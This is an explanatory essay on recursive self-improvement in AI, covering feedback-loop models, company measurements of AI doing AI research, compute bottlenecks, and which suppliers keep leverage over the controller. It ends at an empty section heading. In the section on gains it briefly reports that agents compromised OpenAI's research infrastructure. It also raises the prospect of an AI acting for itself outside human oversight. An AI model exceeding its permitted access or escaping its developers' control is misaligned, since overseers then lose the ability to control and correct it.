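# Who would gain from self-improving AI, and what would make the gains shared?

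## What is self-improving AI, and what gains would there be to share?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. People have long used software to write software and computers to design chips, but machines now do more of the work. At the leading AI companies, large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, reason and operate a computer) write code, run experiments and monitor the training of their successors. If they come to do most of that work, whoever controls them would own something like a research staff made of software, and might grow rich from it while needing few workers, customers, investors or taxpayers. Owners of new technologies have so far passed on much of what they gained, partly because they needed those people.

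### Good's argument, and four claims that people run together

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

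The argument shows that the machine could make some improvement, but not that each improvement would come as easily as the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process has to wait for something the machine cannot supply, such as chips or data. They credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who extended Good's argument in 2001 and 2008, with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

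The phrase has since come to mean several things. In a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists behind that paper found that some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for full autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term in the last sense, for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says "We are not there yet". *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, by Weston and Foerster (2025) at Meta, lists seven uses of "self-improvement", starting with ordinary training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers.

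Separating four claims about self-improving AI clears up much of the confusion. The weakest is that there is a feedback loop, meaning that a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. A blacksmith who uses a hammer to forge a better hammer has a feedback loop. AI has two that matter here. In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further algorithmic improvements. In the economic feedback loop, more capable AI earns more money, which buys chips and data that make AI more capable. Economists measure the strength of each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If models that are 1% more capable make research 0.5% faster, the elasticity of that link is 0.5.

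A stronger claim is that AI can do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that AI, working on its own, makes improvements at least as good as human researchers would for the same cost. Even that does not guarantee faster progress. If a company replaces all 1,000 of its researchers with software that does the work of 2,000, but each new advance takes three times the effort of the last one, progress slows down.

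Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A speed-up like this isn't necessarily self-sustaining, because a new technique can speed up progress once and then stop yielding gains. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own, though they seem to be getting stronger.

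An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense economists use, means that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the doublings instead take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by one, two, three, four), progress still accelerates, but the total time grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given date. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, and most people who use the phrase just mean extremely fast progress.

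None of the four is the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work. The core loop only requires AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which models keep getting better at making algorithms efficient while their usefulness in the wider economy lags. AI might then improve itself a great deal while producing rather few gains to share.

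### How much AI research does AI do now?

Most of the figures come from the companies that build the systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages, sorted them into 542 categories, and had Claude rate AI's role in each, using Epoch AI's levels of automation from 0 to 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

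That is a steep rise for six months, even allowing for Claude grading Claude. But the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress, since the tasks people still do may be the ones that limit overall progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, raises the same problem about its own numbers. In it, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour. That figure measures running time and is little evidence of what the agents achieved. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up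 a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed at 75% of the coding for "inference", the stage at which a finished model answers its users.

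Outside evidence exists for one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the result: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. Globaia's summary of the same findings notes that AI cannot yet make highly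 significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Models seem to find choosing what to try, and inventing something new, harder than carrying out a plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Inventing looks weaker than choosing, though the evidence is thin because most tests set narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. Agents now make progress on such tasks, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In each of its two case studies, agents had a harder task, which was to answer the central question of an unpublished paper with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They handled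 all the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors rejected the results.

So the core feedback loop is running with people still in it, though how long they will stay in it is disputed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one extrapolation of Anthropic's index in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This projects far ahead from a few months of data, but neither company's figures rule it out.

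### The gains, and who might hold them

Money is the easiest gain to see, either as profit or as an increase in the value of a company's shares. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Willison (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. A large part of this revenue goes to chips rather than profit, but that spending is how the economic feedback loop works.

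Other gains may not appear in any company's accounts. If AI does a furniture maker's design work and bookkeeping for less, tables may get cheaper, which would benefit the people who buy them. OpenAI gives the falling cost of "advanced intelligence" as one of its reasons for automating research. Scientific results are a different kind of gain because many people can use them at once. When one hospital uses the recipe for a new drug, every other hospital can still use it, unless a patent or secrecy prevents it.

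Another gain would be political and military power, such as the ability to break into an enemy's networks or direct a fleet of drones. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own risk rules. This kind of power is hard to share because its value lies in having more of it than somebody else.

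The first claim on these gains goes to the controller, meaning the person, firm or state that decides what an AI system does and receives what it earns. At present the controllers are mostly firms. A state could become one by taking over a company or building its own systems. A system could also act for itself, following nobody's instructions and deciding how to use its own earnings, a case that Good's condition about docility left out. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full self-improvement. In July 2026 it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. No AI took the profits, but the episode shows that a company can own a system without fully controlling it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer,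 argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Weston and Foerster go further and want AI built to do research together with people at every step. A company that followed their plan would still need human researchers, by its own choice.

### How gains reach other people today

People who neither invented nor own a technology can still gain from it through five main channels. Most of these channels depend on outside pressure to share, meaning any way other people can make whoever controls the technology worse off for keeping the gains.

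| Channel | Everyday example | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | A crane driver earns more than a labourer with a shovel | Workers can strike, or leave for another employer |
| Lower prices | A new television costs less than a worse one did ten years ago | Customers can buy from a rival |
| Dividends | A retired teacher's pension fund owns shares in a phone maker | Firms need investors' money, and shareholders have legal rights |
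| Taxes | Tax on a software firm's profits helps to pay for a school | The state can fine or imprison those who refuse, and voters can replace the government |
| Gifts | A company's founder pays for a children's clinic | Reputation and conscience; nobody can demand the gift |

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI mostly adapt these channels. A windfall clause turns the gift into a firm's binding promise to give away a set part of its profits if they become extremely large. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund of shares and other assets whose returns pay for public spending or dividends. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, while universal basic capital gives everyone income-earning assets of their own, such as shares.

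The labour share, the part of national income that people receive as wages, is one useful measure of how well any of this works. The rest of the income goes to the owners of capital and land. Suppose a village has an income of 100 coins a year, of which 60 are wages and 40 go to the owners of the mill and the fields. The labour share is 60%. If a new machine raises the village's income to 200 coins and total wages to 80, the workers have 20 coins more than before, but the labour share falls to 40%. Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls, though a larger part of the income then depends on who owns the machine.

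Economic rent is income above what it took to get someone to make the investment or do the work. If the mill owner would have bought the machine for a return of 10 coins a year and it brings in 25, the other 15 are rent. The machine would still have been worth buying with a tax of up to 15 coins a year. Rent is harder to identify in AI companies' profits, because investors put in their money without knowing which firm would succeed. Part of the winner's profit is the reward that persuaded people to take that risk, and only the rest is rent.

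Most of these pressures depend to some degree on the controller needing other people. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who has no use for the strikers' work. Shareholders may keep their legal rights after a firm stops needing new investors, but the firm then has less reason to offer such rights to anyone else. Sellers cut prices when they want customers and fear a rival. A state can tax a firm that needs nobody, as long as the state is stronger than the firm, but the state itself has relied on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Only gifts don't require the giver to need anyone, and the giver has always been able to stop them at will.

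## Would the feedback loop free its controller from needing other people?

Economists built their models of AI progress to forecast its speed, but the models also show what that progress depends on. They can therefore help identify whose refusal to cooperate would slow a company down. Cunningham and colleagues build their model in stages, adding one kind of dependence at a time.

### From one loop to several

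They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Applied to AI, it tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power ("compute") to train a model to a given standard. Training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, now takes about one seven-hundredth of the time it took then. In the equation, the pace of improvement depends on the number of researchers and how efficient the algorithms already are.

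Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier to find, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, because fewer easy discoveries remain. An elasticity measures the net effect. If doubling efficiency also doubles the pace of improvement, the elasticity is one, and efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If the elasticity is higher, growth speeds up, and if it is lower, growth slows unless more researchers join. Economists studying industries from farming to semiconductors put the figure well below one, and estimates for software and AI are also below one when people do all the research.

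AI that helps with research adds the core feedback loop. Let *s* stand for the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of improvement. Let *c* be the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms get 1% better, and *r* the percentage by which improvements speed up when AI becomes 1% more capable. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so the core loop contributes *r* × *c*. Progress accelerates with no growth in researchers or chips if

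*s* + *r* × *c* > 1

With invented numbers, if *s* is 0.4, *c* is 2 and *r* is 0.21, the total is 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82, and progress slows unless somebody supplies more researchers or chips. If *r* rises to 0.33, the total is 1.06, and progress accelerates with the researchers and chips already there.

The next stage adds bottlenecks, which leave the condition unchanged but can shrink *r* or *c* while the loop is running. AI agents that write code very quickly may still have to wait for a person to choose between two projects, for chips to become available for testing an idea, or for good data. AI may also exhaust the possible gains in the part of the work it does well. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even the best engineer can only double its speed. Where training needs two separate steps, speeding up one leaves training limited by the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore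 expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't yet improve.

The last stage adds the economic feedback loop, in which AI's output pays for compute and data. The condition becomes

(*r* × *c*) / (1 − *s*) + *y* × (*t* + *d*) + *c* × *y* × (*e* + *k*) / (1 − *s*) > 1

where the letters have these meanings:

| Letter | When this rises by 1% | This rises | Example value |
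|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Algorithmic efficiency | Pace of improvement, directly | 0.4% |
| *c* | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 2% |
| *r* | AI capability | Pace of improvement | 0.21% |
| *y* | AI capability | Output | 0.1% |
| *t* | Compute for training | AI capability | 2% |
| *d* | Data | AI capability | 0.5% |
| *e* | Compute for experiments | Pace of improvement | 0.5% |
| *k* | Compute for running AI researchers | Pace of improvement | 0.25% |

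The left term is the core loop again, with its strength divided by 1 − *s*, the gap that the direct effect leaves below one. The middle term covers money spent on training compute and data, which makes AI more capable without better algorithms. The right term covers money spent on experiments and on running AI researchers, both of which speed up the search for better algorithms. With the example values, the three terms are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.2. The equation assumes that 1% more output buys 1% more of each kind of compute and 1% more data.

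Output can mean the whole economy's output, but Cunningham and colleagues also allow it to mean a single AI company's revenue, as long as the company doesn't buy enough chips to drive up their price. They point out that this company-level loop is already running. They also suggest treating output as the company's whole budget, since AI companies still get most of the money they spend from investors who expect future revenue. In that case, *y* measures how much more money customers and investors together provide when the AI improves.

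### What the sum implies for bargaining

This argument is an inference from Cunningham and colleagues' equation, since they don't discuss bargaining power. In the example, the core loop contributes 0.7 and the economic loops add 0.5. The sum exceeds one only while customers and investors keep paying more for better AI. If they all stopped, *y* would fall to zero, leaving 0.7, and progress would slow. They can therefore threaten to stop, which gives the company a reason to offer customers low prices or investors good returns.

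If *r* rises to 0.33, the core loop becomes 1.1, and the acceleration continues even if *y* is zero. The company may still want customers, but they can no longer stop the acceleration by refusing to buy.

Leverage depends on which loops carry the sum past one. A company at 0.7 + 0.5 and another at 1.1 + 0.1 both accelerate with a total of 1.2, but only the first would stop accelerating if the money stopped growing. The route through training compute and data could also exceed one by itself, so that progress accelerates purely because a growing business buys more chips. Customers would then have the most leverage possible in this model.

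Customers have that leverage only as a group. If one customer cancels her subscription, *y* barely changes. Customers would have to act together, though they usually don't know each other, or lawmakers would have to act for them.

A company can also make progress with a sum below one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar threshold and simulates several cases with illustrative numbers. In one, feedback never reaches the threshold but still shortens the time to AGI from 24 years to about 21. A company content with that kind of progress, or whose AI is already good enough for its purposes, could give up its customers and accept the loss.

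The biggest limit on the result is that a company needing "no growth in outside inputs" may still need a constant level of them. When *y* is zero, revenue has stopped rising with capability, but the equation still assumes the company keeps all its current researchers and chips. If customers actually left, it would have to pay for electricity from savings. Chips also wear out, so keeping even a constant stock requires deliveries.

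A second model leads to the same conclusion about researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress shrinks the human share but never to zero, and progress can still accelerate with a constant number of researchers. But the tasks complement each other, so doing a lot of one can't make up for doing none of another. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, a company with 1,000 researchers and AI that can do 90% of the tasks could get at most about 370 times as much research done as the people could alone, however many chips it had. That ceiling would fall by half if half of the researchers resigned, and research would stop if they all did.

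This suggests, again as an inference, that the last researchers could become more powerful as AI takes over their colleagues' work, because more of the total output would depend on each of them. They would keep that power only until someone could train AI to do the remaining tasks, and a company facing a strike would have a strong reason to try.

The equations leave out several other inputs because they are so steady. A data centre stands on land that somebody could take away. The company relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to keep thieves and saboteurs off the site. A core loop of 1.1 does not protect the company from someone who can enter the building and switch off the machines.

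### How strong is the core loop now?

To estimate how close AI is to meeting the core-loop condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three numbers whose product must be greater than one. One is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and find that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

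The remaining number is how much extra research effort each point on the index brings. If the return to research is one, progress slows unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

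The actual productivity gain seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI did nothing for research productivity at the start of that period and had quadrupled it by the end, or about 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen roughly tenfold.

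Anthropic's staff estimated the fourfold gain in their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be 4% per point instead of 9%. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the most recent points were probably worth more than the early ones.

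The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 finding that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. Using the tenfold figure, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The threshold could just as plausibly be too low, because research effort may be growing faster than they assume. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

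Later evidence hasn't settled the question. METR's October assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of progress rather than research effort, so its result can't be used directly in the formula, but it gives no reason to raise the 9%.

Also in October, Tadepalli published a separate calibration that falls almost exactly at the threshold. It requires both the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and the amount of research each chip yields on those tasks to improve fast enough. A company whose AI can do every task will still make little progress if it can afford to run only a few copies.

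The share of tasks that AI can do seems to be growing quickly. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI completes half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Part of the growth comes from extra training compute, which a software-only acceleration wouldn't have. Excluding that part, he estimates the return on this side at 3.45, where anything above one is enough.

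The return on efficiency is only 1.07. Each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the feedback loop needs a factor of two to keep going. Because his inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the runs, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for almost half of the uncertainty. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

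Neither calibration shows that a company could do without its customers today. But in both, the threshold for doing so is close enough to current conditions that better measurements might put a company on either side of it.

### Does research run out of chips?

Tadepalli leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, which are the subject of the main dispute about the core loop. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection that AI researchers have to test their ideas in compute-heavy experiments, and past some point more thinking may achieve nothing without more chips. If that is right, chip makers keep their leverage however capable the software becomes.

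Eth and Davidson opened this round of the debate with *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress would accelerate if AI took over the research completely. To find out, they compared how quickly software had improved in the past with how quickly the effort put into it had grown. In Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, their estimate of the return to research is between 1 and 4, so the loop would at least sustain itself. But past researchers also got more chips every year, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the people and how much from the chips.

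In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether chips and thinking can replace each other in AI research. If they are substitutes, a team short of chips can design smaller and cleverer experiments. If they are complements, like taxis and drivers, adding more of one soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu show mathematically that with substitutes, an intelligence explosion requires only that AI improves itself faster than ideas get harder to find. With complements, the available chips cap research effort, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI.

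One paper used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far companies shifted towards chips as chips became cheaper relative to staff. It found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Anything above one means chips and staff are substitutes, so this result supports the possibility of a software explosion.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that an experiment is useful only if it is nearly as large as the biggest current models, so researchers need a number of large experiments rather than a quantity of chips. On the same observations, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution. The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper over the decade, while a single experiment at the frontier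 became more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay.

The data can't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed it was always one third of training compute. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is close to the reverse, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't harm the results, but as Whitfill and Wu point out, a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort the second.

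Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They suppose that compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, so doubling the number of AI researchers with the same chips raises the effort by only about a quarter. This assumption cuts the return to research to a third of what it would otherwise be, and puts it below one. They would prefer experiments to more arguments, such as giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they achieve.

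*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic answer. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. When AI does all of the software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors, a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

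In the model, though, the money comes from rising output, and progress in other sectors makes up for diminishing returns in software. An explosion like that could be extremely fast and still depend on customers and chip factories throughout, so other people could keep some leverage over its controller.

Training may also require a growing stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the best new ideas work only at a large scale, a company with a constant stock of chips could discover them but be unable to use them. But researchers may have found ideas for large models because they kept getting more chips. AI with a constant stock might look for methods that work with the chips it has, as academics with small budgets already do.

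Burtsev treats chips and power mainly as a limit on which systems a company can put to use, so they don't change the strength of the loop. He also finds that several companies can cross the threshold together when none could alone, because each builds on the others' discoveries. A controller might therefore need other AI developers for their ideas, even while it worries that these rivals could catch up.

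The case that chips could hold back research seems stronger than the case against it, at least for frontier work. But nobody has measured how much they would slow it, and a company would find out only when its AI researchers had to wait for machines.

### If AI improves only at tasks that are easy to check

So far "capability" has meant one thing, but Cunningham and colleagues split it in two. Narrow capability helps to find better algorithms, and broad capability raises economic output. The split allows for an acceleration in narrow capability alone. This could happen because a computer can check within hours whether a change to a training program made it faster, while it might take years to find out whether a new way of organizing hospital wards was better.

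Only narrow capability enters the core loop, so algorithmic progress can take off without help from broad capability. Broad capability may not take off too if each further gain in algorithms adds less to AI's usefulness elsewhere, perhaps because there is too little data about messy real-world work. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely than one in broad capabilities.

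Even the narrow loop may run into limits. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which people compete for the fastest time. The agents made their first gains cheaply, but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep going, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple-pickers who quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the higher ones.

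Forethought argues that the split between narrow and broad wouldn't last. If AI inside a data centre invents a way to learn from very few examples, the method will very likely work on real-world tasks too, and the AI would have access to some of those tasks to test it on. This is plausible for learning methods in general, but less convincing for work where even a fast learner has to wait for results, as with the hospital wards.

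If the acceleration were narrow, the controller could keep improving its algorithms without rising sales, but it would still need people for almost everything else, from building power stations to arguing in court. Success at breaking into computer systems is, like success at coding, fairly easy to check, so even a narrow system could become good at it and give its controller considerable power over others. If narrow progress later became broad, the people the controller still needed would lose their leverage, perhaps quite suddenly, so they would do better to bargain before then.

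### Who could still withhold what?

The value of a threat depends on how quickly it takes effect. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If a chip maker stopped deliveries at the start of such a year, the AI company would still have its existing chips, and the explosion might be over before many of them failed. If a power company cut the supply, the machines would stop the same day, unless the site had its own generators.

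Suppliers also differ in how long AI would take to replace them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software quickly, chip designs more slowly, and chip production slowest of all, since that takes factories and machinery. AI could replace researchers first. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR survey about speed rather than automation, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of compute and algorithms combined would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

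The timings below are rough judgements based on those delays and forecasts.

| Supplier | What they supply | How soon AI could replace them | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Choice of projects, judgement of results, supervision | Most tasks perhaps within a few years; the last ones could take much longer | Their work, and what they know if they leave for a rival |
| Customers | Revenue, and data from their use of AI | AI doesn't replace them, but a company could stop needing sales growth once the core loop exceeds one | Future purchases |
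| Investors | Money before there is enough revenue | No AI needed: they matter less as soon as revenue covers spending | New money, but not what the company has already spent |
| Chip makers | New chips and replacements | Design fairly soon; production probably much later, because it needs factories | Future deliveries, but not chips already installed |
| Power companies | Electricity and a connection to the grid | Slowly; a company can build its own plant, but needs equipment, fuel and workers | Electricity, with immediate effect |
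| Governments | Property rights, permits, courts, protection from attack | Only if the controller could defend itself and its supplies | Permits and protection; they can also seize the site |

Investors are likely to be the first to lose their leverage over the loop's controller, for an ordinary commercial reason. Chip makers, power companies and governments seem likely to keep theirs much longer. Local opposition alone stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

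A supplier that is hard to replace can get a share of the gains, but only for itself. If a chip maker can stall an AI company by withholding chips, it will charge more, and the extra money will go mostly to its own shareholders and staff. A rich enough controller could also buy the chip maker, or sign a decades-long contract with a power company. The controller's needs would therefore lead it to share widely only if it depended on something it could neither replace nor do without for long, and if the people who could withhold it were able to act together and were either numerous or answerable to the public.

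## Would competition pass the gains on to everyone else?

A customer who cancels her subscription barely affects an AI company, but she can still share in its gains if a rival wants her business. Suppose two firms each spend $90 to translate a contract and charge $95. One adopts AI and cuts its cost to $40. It can now charge $89, win nearly all the work and keep $49 per contract. Then the other firm adopts a slightly worse AI that cuts its cost to $50, and the first firm can no longer charge much more than $50 without losing customers. Customers now pay about $45 less than the original $95, and the first firm keeps about $10 per contract.

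Neither firm has to be generous for this to happen. The runner-up's cost sets the price, so the leader keeps only its cost advantage over the runner-up, and customers get the rest. Similarly, a company with the best AI model can charge only as much extra as its improvement over the next-best model is worth to the buyer. How much of the gains from self-improving AI would reach customers therefore depends largely on how far ahead the leader gets.

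### How much innovators have kept in the past

In most industries the leader hasn't stayed far ahead for long. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations as Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits a firm earns because it has innovated.

Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of producing something. He estimated what share of the saving the innovator keeps as profit at first, and how fast that profit disappears as rivals catch up. By comparing productivity with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he put the initial share at about 7% and the rate of decline at about 20% a year. At those rates, if an innovation saves $100 million a year, the innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5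 million in the third. After ten years it has kept about $31 million of the $1 billion saved, and its profit has almost gone, though the saving continues.

The 2% is an average over a whole economy, and some firms with strong patents or dominant positions kept far more. Companies don't list profit from innovation separately in their accounts, so Nordhaus had to infer it from total profits, which also change for other reasons. His figure also leaves out inventors' salaries, which count as costs.

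The 20% a year is the number to question for self-improving AI, because it reflects a world in which rivals had time to copy an innovation before the innovator produced the next one. A company whose AI kept finding improvements could lose its profit on each one just as quickly and still stay far ahead.

### What users gain from AI now

So far, users of AI seem to be doing well. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum of money, picked at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each sum shows how much compensation users would need. Anyone who gives up a product also stops paying for it, so this amount measures consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price.

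In March 2026 the average user would have needed $124.50 a month to give up generative AI, up from $98 in July 2025. With about 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in the earlier survey. An update by Nguyen, also called *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

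Half of the users in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month, well below the average, so a minority who value it highly get most of the surplus. The estimate could be too low, because about 12% of people refused even $500 and the calculation excludes any value above that amount. It could also be too high, because nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may exaggerate when the choice is imaginary.

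Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with an estimate of $14.2 billion for what consumers worldwide paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. They conclude that consumers get most of the benefit, in line with Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only a small share, which they cite as around 3%. But the comparison leaves out sales to businesses, and by the summer of 2026 the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone exceeded $100 billion. Businesses presumably also gain more than they pay, though the survey doesn't cover them. Consumers have gained a lot, but AI companies may be keeping a much larger share than innovators did in Nordhaus's data.

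Users may do so well because the typical user could switch chatbots without losing much. The survey provides some evidence for this. People who used several AI tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar answers. If switching is that easy, no single company could charge the typical user $124 a month, even if she valued having some chatbot that highly.

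When the customer is a business, a household benefits only if that business has competitors too. An insurer that uses AI to handle claims more cheaply will cut its premiums if other insurers do the same, and may otherwise keep the saving. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research by Babina and colleagues on American firms that invested heavily in AI. Those firms grew faster, but the gains went mainly to the larger ones, and their industries became more concentrated.

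### What has happened to prices

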